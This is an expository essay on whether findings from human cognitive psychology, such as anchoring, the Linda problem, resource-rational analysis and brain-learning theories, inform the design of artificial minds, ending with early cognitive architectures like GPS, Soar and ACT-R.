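# Does research on human cognition bear on designing artificial minds?

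## The question and the research it draws on

Research on human cognition is the experimental and theoretical study of how people perceive, remember, reason and decide. Since the 1970s much of it has dealt with mistakes, and psychologists have documented dozens of ways human judgment departs from logic and probability theory. Over the same period others have been trying to build artificial minds, meaning systems that reason and act across many tasks. People still disagree about whether the psychologists' findings help in building such systems.

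In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among those who had received a 10 and 45 among those who had received a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap. Psychologists call this tendency for estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number "anchoring".

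Someone building a machine that makes estimates might respond to anchoring in one of three ways. They might expect the machine to have the same flaw and test for it. They might suspect that the process behind anchoring is useful most of the time and copy that process. Or they might treat anchoring as a fact about brains and ignore it. Each response has had serious defenders, and the choice between them depends on why people anchor and what sort of machine they are building.

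### Heuristics and biases

Anchoring is one of the early results of the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Tversky and Kahneman started. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of correct reasoning, such as a rule of logic, probability or decision theory. The programme's main idea is that people rely on a small number of heuristics, which mostly serve them well but also lead to errors in predictable directions.

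The proposed shortcut behind anchoring is to start from an initial value and adjust it, and the error comes from adjusting too little. In a second experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. Nobody had given these students an irrelevant number to start from. Presumably they multiplied the first few figures and guessed upwards from there, which is reasonable with five seconds, but stopped far too early. Resource-rational analysis, which explains a mental process as the best use of limited time and computation, starts from cases like this one.

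The programme's other famous experiment concerns a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. This breaks the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they named representativeness, and that Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

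They then tried several ways to eliminate the error. People might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", so a new group of 119 rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes little sense. Even so, 82% rated the conjunction higher. Asking students which of the two statements they would bet on, with $10 for a winning bet, cut the error rate to 56%. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the rate was 36%. But when doctoral students in decision science ranked eight statements about Linda, with the two critical ones mixed in, 85% made the error. Training seems to have helped mainly when the comparison was obvious.

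Many psychologists explain results like these with dual-process theory, the view that fast, intuitive thought produces many errors and that slow, deliberate thought can correct them. Fast processes run without conscious effort, and many can run at once. Slow ones take effort and mostly run one at a time, so people avoid them when they can. On this account, people notice Linda's resemblance to a feminist immediately but need effort to recall the conjunction rule. The theory fits the graduate students' results well enough, but it fits another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests less well. They showed 58 undergraduates a valid argument from the conjunction rule next to an invalid one from resemblance, and 65% found the invalid one more convincing. Although the test encouraged deliberation, many of these students did not recognize that the rule determines the answer, and slowing down does not give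 people that understanding.

### Are the errors really errors?

The 85% figure is a fact about how people reason. Calling the students' answer a mistake also requires a claim about how people should reason, namely that the conjunction rule is the right standard for the question the students thought they were answering. How to help people reason better is a third question, and researchers can make progress on it without settling which standard is right.

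Medical testing gives the clearest example of such help. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who tests positive is ill is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5, but most people cannot work this out. The same facts can be given as counts, or "natural frequencies". Of 100 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 90 who are healthy, 9 also test positive, so 9 of the 18 people who test positive are ill. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes a study of 160 gynaecologists who were given a similar problem about mammograms. Only 21% got it right from conditional probabilities, but 87% did after they had learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies.

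Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, is the best-known critic of the heuristics-and-biases programme. He accepts that people make errors, but argues that researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic bias where there is only random error or no verifiable error at all. His criticism rests on a different idea of good reasoning. In *The rationality wars* (2024), he argues that probability theory and expected utility are the right standard only in "small worlds", such as roulette, where the decision-maker knows every possible outcome in advance. In other situations, such as launching a new product, he thinks a heuristic should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality.

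Picking the winner at Wimbledon by name recognition alone did as well as or better than both the official rankings and the experts' seedings, according to the *Behavioral Economics Guide 2016*. Not recognising some players helps because the ones people have heard of tend to be good. Gigerenzer and two colleagues also searched more than a thousand articles for evidence that breaking the rules of logic or probability leaves people poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found almost none. He grants that this lack of evidence doesn't show that breaking the rules is harmless.

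The two sides have clashed most directly over the Linda problem. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence", and that a polite listener will pick one that makes Linda's life story relevant. When they asked 18 students in Munich to paraphrase the word, only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. They then asked students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. None of 20 students made the error in one study, and 3 of 23 did in another, compared with 82–88% when students ranked probabilities. By their reckoning, slightly less than half of that drop came from asking for estimates instead of rankings. But when they kept the 200 women, asked for estimates and put the word "probability" back, 16 of 24 students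 made the error.

So wording explains much of the error, but probably not all of it, because Tversky and Kahneman had also run a version that didn't use the word "probability". They offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, whose mix of colours looks more typical of the die but which can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence. Anchoring is also hard to reconcile with the charitable reading. A number in a question is often a hint, and it is sensible to treat it as one, but the people in the United Nations study had watched the number come off a wheel and so had little reason to do that.

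The argument affects which features of human reasoning a machine's designer would want to copy or avoid. A machine that answers the Linda problem as people do has a defect if Tversky and Kahneman are right, but if Gigerenzer is right, its answer may just reflect a correct reading of the question.

### Which findings hold up

Some findings in this literature have not replicated. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring and the effect of describing the same choice in terms of lives saved or lives lost. In the anchoring task, participants saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low, rather than a number from a wheel, before estimating such things as the height of Mount Everest. The result therefore supports anchoring in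 general more directly than it supports anchoring on random numbers.

The two outright failures were both cases of social priming, the claim that brief exposure to a word or image changes people's later attitudes or behaviour without their noticing. Glimpses of an American flag did not make participants more conservative, and faint pictures of money did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. The wider record is worse. Of the 70 close replications covered in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, only 17%, or about 12, found a significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author found a significant effect, so few if any of the 52 by independent teams did.

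Kahneman devoted pages of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to priming and later conceded, as Gigerenzer recounts, that he had endorsed the research uncritically. The effect is still disputed. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) attacks a recent meta-analysis that defends it, arguing that defenders pool old and mostly non-preregistered studies when they could be producing the effect in a laboratory. Some of the classic heuristics are also less secure than others. Gigerenzer's group reran Tversky and Kahneman's study of how people judge letter frequencies and found no systematic bias. Anyone who had designed a machine around the psychology of 2011 would have copied some effects that mostly don't exist.

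### What kind of machine, and what kind of help

How findings about human cognition bear on an artificial mind depends on how the mind is made. When programmers write a machine's rules of reasoning by hand, the machine will anchor only if they give it a procedure that starts from whatever number is available and adjusts too little.

A trained mind gets its abilities from examples. The main kind today is the language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually then to follow instructions. Developers don't program anchoring into the model, but people who anchor wrote much of its training text, so experiments are needed to find out whether it anchors too.

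A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a model an "em". An em should show the same anchoring bias as the original brain, and if it didn't, that would be a reason to suspect that the copy was inaccurate.

There are also four separate ways research on people could help a builder, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. The most ambitious is to use the research as a blueprint, by finding out how people solve a problem and building a machine that solves it the same way. If name recognition does predict tennis winners, for example, a forecasting program could use it. This use is weakened the most when a finding fails to replicate or when nobody knows the process behind it.

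Experiments designed for people can also be used to test machines. The Linda problem has fixed wording, a stated standard and a known human error rate, and a tester can give it to a machine without assuming that the machine works like a brain. However, the dispute over the word "probable" also applies to the machine's answers.

Research on human cognition also bears on how machines learn what people want. Engineers call this reward inference when a machine works it out from what people choose or say. For example, an assistant might ask for a client's budget just after the client has seen some arbitrary price. If it takes the answer at face value, it may mistake the influence of that price for what the client wants. Even a machine with no biases of its own would need to know about anchoring to avoid this error. It would also need to know when Gigerenzer is right, or it will treat sensible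 answers as mistakes.

Finally, designers can use the research to check their own thinking. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. People who write detailed scenarios about future machines, or plan to build them, can make the same error. A project with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has about a 48% chance of succeeding (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which most people preferred betting on a chain like that to betting on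 an even chance.

This last use has mattered most to the rationality community, the people and organisations that grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias (2006) and the site that came out of it, LessWrong (2009). Its members aim to correct their own biases, though LessWrong's *Heuristics & Biases* page says that learning about a bias does not seem to be enough to avoid it. They have long disagreed over whether artificial minds are part of that project or a distraction from it.

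## Theoretical arguments for and against learning from human minds

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one of the best-known reasons to doubt that human psychology is a good guide to artificial minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he asked readers to picture a map of every possible mind, with all of humanity in one tiny dot. He argued that someone who has studied only the dot knows very little about the rest of the map.

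The argument starts from how alike people are, which *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) explains using a simplified eye. If an eye needed five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and only 20% of the population carried each gene, the chance of inheriting all five would be 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Natural selection can hardly favour a five-part organ that almost nobody has, so complicated organs evolve gradually, with each new part building on parts that nearly everyone already carries. The brain is a complicated organ, so people's brains share a design.

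There are, on the other hand, about 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds, even counting only those whose full design fits into a trillion bits. Yudkowsky points out that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

He also thinks the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people because it sounds like the name of a natural group. Humans are such a group, since they share a brain architecture, but artificial minds may have little in common except being artificial. He compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck. People tend to predict what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place, or they decide that no mind would do something because they can think of reasons not to do it themselves, and both are ways of generalising from human minds. Psychologists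 have found anchoring in many groups of people, but by this reasoning their findings are good evidence about other humans and only weak evidence about a mind built some other way.

The number of possible minds is weaker evidence against generalizations about them than it seems, because a claim can have endless chances to be false and still be true. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and none of them is prime. Similarly, any mind that runs on a physical computer has finite memory and needs time to think, however strange its design. So the argument works well against generalizing traits that people have because of their particular history, but it doesn't work against generalizing traits that follow from constraints on every mind.

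One early reader asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind, since he counted human brains, excluded evolution and was unsure about a theoretical system called AIXI. It is hard to say what minds have in common without knowing which things are minds. Another, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected one of Yudkowsky's illustrations. Yudkowsky had noted that animals, plants and bacteria all use essentially the same enzyme, ATP synthase, and said that two AIs might differ more than a person and a petunia do. Goetz replied that the enzyme is only a building block, and that sharing it doesn't make organisms alike, just as sharing the word "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* much like a restaurant menu.

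The idea of a space of minds is older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces it to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman and argues that if minds are software, there are infinitely many of them. But no way of picking from an infinite list of designs gives each one the same chance, so a phrase like "most possible minds" has no clear meaning until someone specifies how to pick one. Yudkowsky's trillion-bit limit makes the list finite but gives no reason to treat the designs on it as equally likely.

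### From possible minds to likely ones

People who build AI choose from a small fraction of the possible designs, because they want machines that do useful work and have only certain methods, computers and data to make them with. Writers similarly choose from the tiny fraction of strings that mean something to readers. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ ways to type 100 letters, but since nearly all of them are gibberish, that number doesn't help anyone predict what a writer will write.

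When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay on LessWrong, a reader called stcredzero agreed that the possible AIs may be practically boundless, but objected by asking about the ones that people could discover or invent in the near future.

This weakens the argument as a forecast, but the designs within reach could still all be very unlike human minds. To find out, we have to look at how people make each kind of machine, which is a version of Yudkowsky's own advice to work out what a mind will do from how it is put together. An em, or emulated brain, starts out humanlike because its makers copied a brain. Programmers can make a hand-written program as strange as they like. Developers train a language model on what people have written, but the learning procedure differs from a child's development in many ways, so the model could end up close to people in some respects and very far from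 them in others.

The size of the space of possible minds also matters differently to a designer than to a forecaster. If nearly all designs fail, a working example is valuable, and the brain is the only example of general intelligence that evolution has produced on Earth. Designers can start their search near a mind that works without believing that all minds resemble ours. How much they can learn from the brain depends on what kind of thing it is.

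### Evolved modules or a general learner?

Evolved modularity is the view that the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms shaped by evolution. Its best-known advocates are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of programs. In their account, each program evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, choosing mates or watching for predators. If they are right, a designer who copied the details of human thought would mostly copy solutions to hunter-gatherers' problems.

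Yudkowsky drew heavily on their work in *Levels of Organization*. He blamed many of AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. In his view, intelligence needs many different parts that depend on one another. But he didn't think designers should copy the parts evolution produced, and he called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Evolution can keep a new part only if it is immediately useful, whereas an engineer can plan ahead and change several parts at once.

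He also warned designers against leaving out parts of the human mind too quickly. For example, he cited evidence from brain damage that the brain's machinery for recognising faces also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise, so a designer who left it out of an early AI could lose more than face recognition. He thought early AI researchers made a similar mistake when they assumed that a general intelligence didn't need senses, without first asking what the senses contribute to thought. Studying even a modular brain can therefore help a designer identify which jobs some part of the machine will have to do, though it helps much less with how to do them.

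*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), a LessWrong post, defends nearly the opposite view. Its universal learning hypothesis is that most human skills come from a few general learning algorithms applied to experience. Cannell accepts that evolution supplied the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and some simple circuits, but he thinks people learn almost everything else. One of his reasons is that the genome is too small to specify each connection in the human brain's main visual area, which has about 200 million neurons.

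His best evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In a study published in 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed feature detectors like those in visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with a normal visual area. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

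If Cannell is right, many biases exist because people haven't had the time or motivation to learn a better procedure. That fits the finding that gynaecologists did far better on the mammogram problem after learning to use natural frequencies. It fits less well with the doctoral students' error about Linda, since they had presumably learned the conjunction rule but didn't notice that it applied.

He also concludes that if general learning algorithms produce the human mind from human experience, similar algorithms trained on similar data could produce something close to it. This conflicts with the spirit of Yudkowsky's map. Human psychology would then be informative about AI because humans and AI had learned from similar data, whether or not engineers had studied psychology.

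One reader objected that specialised brain regions appear in nearly the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one can cause a specific disability, such as face blindness, which people often never fully overcome. Many mammals can also do complicated things straight after birth. Cannell answered that damage to hardware destroys the software learned on it, so injuries fit both theories. He added that animals with small brains and short lives gain less from learning, so we should expect them to rely more on instinct. He called the rewiring evidence decisive, at least for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The experiments do show that a patch of cortex can take over work it doesn't normally do, but they are weaker evidence about the older parts of the brain, which are involved in fear, hunger and other motives.

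Seven years later, in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a LessWrong thread about the site's growing share of AI posts, Cannell wrote that the universal learning hypothesis had turned out "pretty much completely right". He cited the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, both in AI and as a source of models for neuroscience. He argued that the Sequences, the essays on which Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, had therefore relied on assumptions about the brain that "have not aged well".

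Another commenter asked which part of the Sequences relied on those assumptions and thought none did. Cannell pointed to places where Yudkowsky quoted or discussed Tooby and Cosmides, and to the essay on the design space of minds. Critics in the thread replied that he had traced an influence without identifying a false statement. Cannell then explained that he was criticising the background assumptions and their effect on thinking about AI risk, and said the essays were very good as advice on reasoning.

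I think both sides had a point, one might say, but they were answering different questions.

The critics were right about the design-space argument, because none of its premises involves modules. Human minds would still occupy a small part of the space of possible minds even if people learned everything they know. Cannell's point bears on which minds people will build, since developers who train general learners on human data are choosing from only part of that space.

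Deep learning's success is good evidence that a general learning method can produce many abilities without a designer supplying a mechanism for each. It is weaker evidence about how brains learn. Engineers usually train neural networks by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network to work out how to change each connection. Cannell himself wrote in 2015 that backpropagation was not biologically plausible and that there was little consensus on what the brain does instead. People also learn many things from far fewer examples than neural networks need, which suggests they start with more useful expectations.

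Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes a way for evolution and learning to share the work. Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, uses the term "inductive bias" for anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Evolution may have tuned people's inductive biases so that a little experience goes a long way. Engineers have a counterpart called metalearning, or learning to learn. One popular method begins every task t with the same network settings θ and takes one learning step:

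φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ is the network's error on the task, ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which changing the settings would raise that error fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The method then searches for the θ that minimizes the total error after this step, ΣLₜ(φₜ). Each learning step corresponds to an individual's lifetime, and the search for a good θ corresponds to evolution. An engineer can use this arrangement without knowing which modules, if any, the brain contains.

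### Errors that come from limited computation

Some human errors may have a cause that doesn't depend on either theory of the brain. Thinking takes time and energy, and a mind that always worked out the best answer would often finish too late to use it. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian built a definition of rationality around this fact and called it bounded optimality. Traditional definitions rank actions, but theirs ranks the programs that a particular machine can run:

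ℓ* = argmax V(ℓ, M, E, U)

A machine's bounded-optimal program is the one whose results have the highest expected utility when the machine runs it in a given environment. Slow computation lowers a program's expected utility if the environment changes in the meantime.

Suppose a car's computer has one second to decide whether an object in the road is a pedestrian. One program takes 0.8 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A more careful program takes 3 seconds and is right 99% of the time. The quick program is the better choice, even though it makes ten times as many errors. On a computer five times as fast, the careful program takes 0.6 seconds, so it becomes the better choice.

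The psychologist Falk Lieder and Griffiths turned this idea into resource-rational analysis, a method for studying people. A researcher first states the problem that a mental process solves, then lists the procedures the brain could use and the mental resources each would require. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances performance against resource use, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

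Griffiths gives the underlying formula. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility. An agent with limited resources also has to pick a computation c, and should choose the one that maximises

maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

where u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and E_c is the expectation the agent arrives at by doing computation c. In words, the agent should think for as long as thinking improves its choice by more than the thinking costs. Griffiths believes this explains why people disappoint psychologists, who see their errors, and impress computer scientists, who see how much they manage with one brain.

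Anchoring is an example. If someone's first guess is wrong by 40 units and each step of adjustment leaves 80% of the remaining error, the error after n steps is 40 × 0.8ⁿ, and one more step would remove 8 × 0.8ⁿ. A sensible thinker takes that step only if the reduction in error is worth more than the time and effort it takes.

If each step is as undesirable as 1 unit of error, the tenth step is worth taking because it removes about 1.07 units. An eleventh would remove only 0.86, so the thinker stops after 10. Someone who started 40 units too low therefore ends up about 4.3 too low, and someone who started 40 too high ends up about 4.3 too high. Their answers differ by about 8.6 units because they started in different places, which is anchoring, although both stopped at the right step.

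Now let the penalty for each step be 0.1. The thinker takes 20 steps and stops with an error of about 0.5, so the gap between the two people falls to about 0.9. In general, this thinker stops when the error is four to five times the penalty for a step. A bias that comes from scarce computation should therefore shrink when computation is plentiful. A designer with a fast computer would do better to copy the rule for when to stop than the point at which people stop.

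This account fits the students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers, but not the people who watched the wheel of fortune. If it were right about both, paying people for accuracy should make them think longer and reduce their error, just as it would if each step of thinking took less time. If each unit of error mattered twice as much, the thinker in the example would take 13 steps and stop with an error of about 2.2. But Tversky and Kahneman found that payment did not reduce the gap. A defender of the theory could reply that people who know little about the United Nations can't reliably improve their guesses, however long they think. That is plausible, but it would mean that the bias comes from a lack of knowledge, which faster computation wouldn't fix either.

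The method behind this kind of reply is also risky, because researchers who choose the assumed limits on time or computation after seeing an error can make almost any error look efficient. The explanation is much more convincing when someone varies the time or computation available and the bias changes by the predicted amount. Such tests are easier to run on a machine than on a person, and researchers have begun to measure anchoring directly in experiments on language models.

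### Limits that machines need not share

If human thought is a response to human limits, then what we learn from it applies to machines that have the same limits. Griffiths argues that machines can often avoid the human limits on time, computation and communication.

A person has to learn everything from less than a million hours of experience, and some of it quickly. Our ancestors, for example, had to learn to recognise tigers without seeing thousands of them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths estimates that someone talking non-stop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. Because people can't get that much data, they depend on good inductive biases. Engineers can often collect more data instead, which has tended to work better than trying to build in the right biases.

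Limited computation may explain why people break problems into parts. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but finding such a short solution takes a lot of computation. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves but that a person can learn from a short booklet. These methods pass through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Programs that play the board game Go sometimes make moves that experts find alien, because the moves slightly improve the chance of winning much later without serving any goal a human player would recognise.

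People also can't copy what they know directly to another person. Griffiths sees language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals as ways to compensate for this. Engineers can copy the results of one machine's training to another, so machines may not need anything similar, though they might if they have to cooperate without access to each other's internal states.

In 2016, before large language models, Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines should build causal models of the world, start from intuitive theories of physics and psychology, and reuse what they know to learn new tasks quickly. Griffiths asks why people have abilities like these. If people have them because they have little data and one small brain, a machine with more data and computing power might perform as well without them.

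Some machines do have these limits. An assistant that adapts to a new user has to learn from few examples, because people give up on software that learns slowly. A self-driving car has little time to decide. Griffiths's example of a machine with all three limits is a space probe, which has little power, a slow connection to Earth and nobody nearby to help. The theory also applies to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step takes computing time, so their developers, like the person in the anchoring example, have to decide when the reasoning should stop.

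*Less is More* (2025) makes a broader case for learning from human limits. The brain's limited energy supply restricts how much information people can hold in mind at once, and the paper treats this restriction as a design principle that favours simple, efficient codes. The principle is useful for building machines that must run on little power, but it doesn't show that a machine with plenty of power would work better with a human-sized working memory.

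### Can a machine learn to behave like people?

Cannell expects machines trained on human data to end up resembling people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that no feasible training process could achieve this. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they claim that finding it by learning from examples is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast as situations become more complex that no realistic computer could supply them.

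They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and human responses to them. The samples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that gives humanlike responses slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

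Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of responses a person might give to it, B is the set of all possible responses, and n measures how complex the situations are. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses are humanlike, a random guess would be humanlike 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia only has to beat that by the small margin ε(n). She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

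The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of examples, each pairing a string of bits with a single bit, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

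Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a good predictor would have to exist, and if it still failed to after many attempts, there probably wouldn't be one. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it carefully. They add that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would also be a fast way to make the whole.

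The weak point is the distribution D. In the story it describes human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that works for any distribution a computer can sample from efficiently. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) applies the same proof to other tasks. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, although neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

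The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern. Some patterns, such as the output of a good cryptographic scrambling function, can't be learned quickly, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, which a learner with suitable inductive biases could exploit. One possible defence of the proof is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour must include some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and write down intermediate steps, and that a learner who sees those steps may have a much easier task. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, but his objection defeats the proof as it stands and leaves the question to experiment.

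The argument would also be limited in scope even if it were sound. Dr. Ingenia sees only behaviour, so the proof doesn't cover someone who scans a brain and copies its workings. It also doesn't cover machines that do a task well but not as people would, such as the Go programs that play moves alien to human players.

In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely current language models match people. They gave 50 models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning that other researchers had already run on people. For each experiment they calculated R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best models averaged 0.59 on experiments that used only text and 0.43 on those that used video. People matched each other much more closely, with one half of the participants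 predicting the other half's answers with an R² of 0.93 on text and 0.92 on video.

Neither Cannell nor van Rooij and colleagues predicted exactly this result. A score of 0.59 is hard to reconcile with the claim that trained machines fail to capture human behaviour even approximately, though van Rooij and colleagues could answer that laboratory experiments are much simpler than everyday life. Larger and newer models match people better, as Cannell would expect, but they have improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding. For now, a finding about people is a reasonable first guess about how a language model will behave, but a builder who relies on it without testing the model will often be wrong.

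## The engineering record of systems modelled on human thought

Engineers have tried to model machines on people since the 1950s, so we can check the theoretical arguments against what they built. But a machine can resemble a person without anyone having copied a person, which makes the record easy to misread. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) therefore counts only cases in which designers used a finding to construct an algorithm, and leaves out similarities noticed afterwards. He also separates findings about thinking, such as which shortcuts people take, from findings about the biology of the brain. In his view, the biology has had some influence on AI, but the psychology contributed little to its big successes.

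### Programs built from people thinking aloud

In the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began writing programs to solve problems and to explain how people solve them. Newell had already worked on a full-scale simulation of an air-defence station, where, according to the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, the researchers taped and analysed the crew's phone conversations. He and Simon later did something similar with one person at a time. They asked the person to talk while working on a problem, transcribed the talk, and inferred from the transcript what the person knew at each moment and which step produced the next piece of knowledge. Then they wrote a program that took the same kinds of steps, ran it on the same problem and compared its record with the person's. Waterman and Newell called this protocol analysis and tried to automate it with a program that tracked a person's changing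 knowledge from what the person said.

One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A computer could try all 362,880 ways of assigning the other nine digits. People reason from column to column instead. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, so R is odd. In another column O + E gives O, which only works if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. The left-hand column makes R bigger than 5, and since R is odd and can't be 9, it must be 7.

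Newell and Simon tried to capture this selectiveness in the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw. GPS compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't take the action yet, making the action possible becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent now has to find a garage.

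By 1969 GPS could handle eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and some integration from calculus. For each kind, however, a researcher had to specify the possible actions and how to recognise the differences that mattered, which was often the hard part. GPS had a general method but almost no knowledge of its own, and it never got far beyond puzzles.

### Soar and ACT-R

In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists were collecting isolated effects without fitting them together, and urged them to build complete models of the mind. He, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom started one called Soar in the early 1980s. It stores knowledge as if-then rules, a format that cognitive modellers took from the work on GPS. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar sets a goal of working that out, for instance by searching ahead. It saves the answer as a new rule so that it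 doesn't have to search again.

Soar's most impressive application was probably a program that flew simulated American planes in a 1997 military exercise. It flew about 700 missions in 48 hours using more than 5,000 rules, most of which came from people who had studied how pilots make decisions.

ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, stays closer to laboratory data and predicts how long people take and which mistakes they make. Its formula for how available a memory is, for example, is

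B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

where tⱼ is the time since the person last used the memory for the jth time and d is usually 0.5. A use four days ago adds half as much to the sum as a use yesterday. Anderson and Lael Schooler found that the chance of needing a piece of information again falls in much the same way, whether the information is a word in newspaper headlines or the name of someone who sends emails. Forgetting may therefore be a sensible way to keep useful memories within reach.

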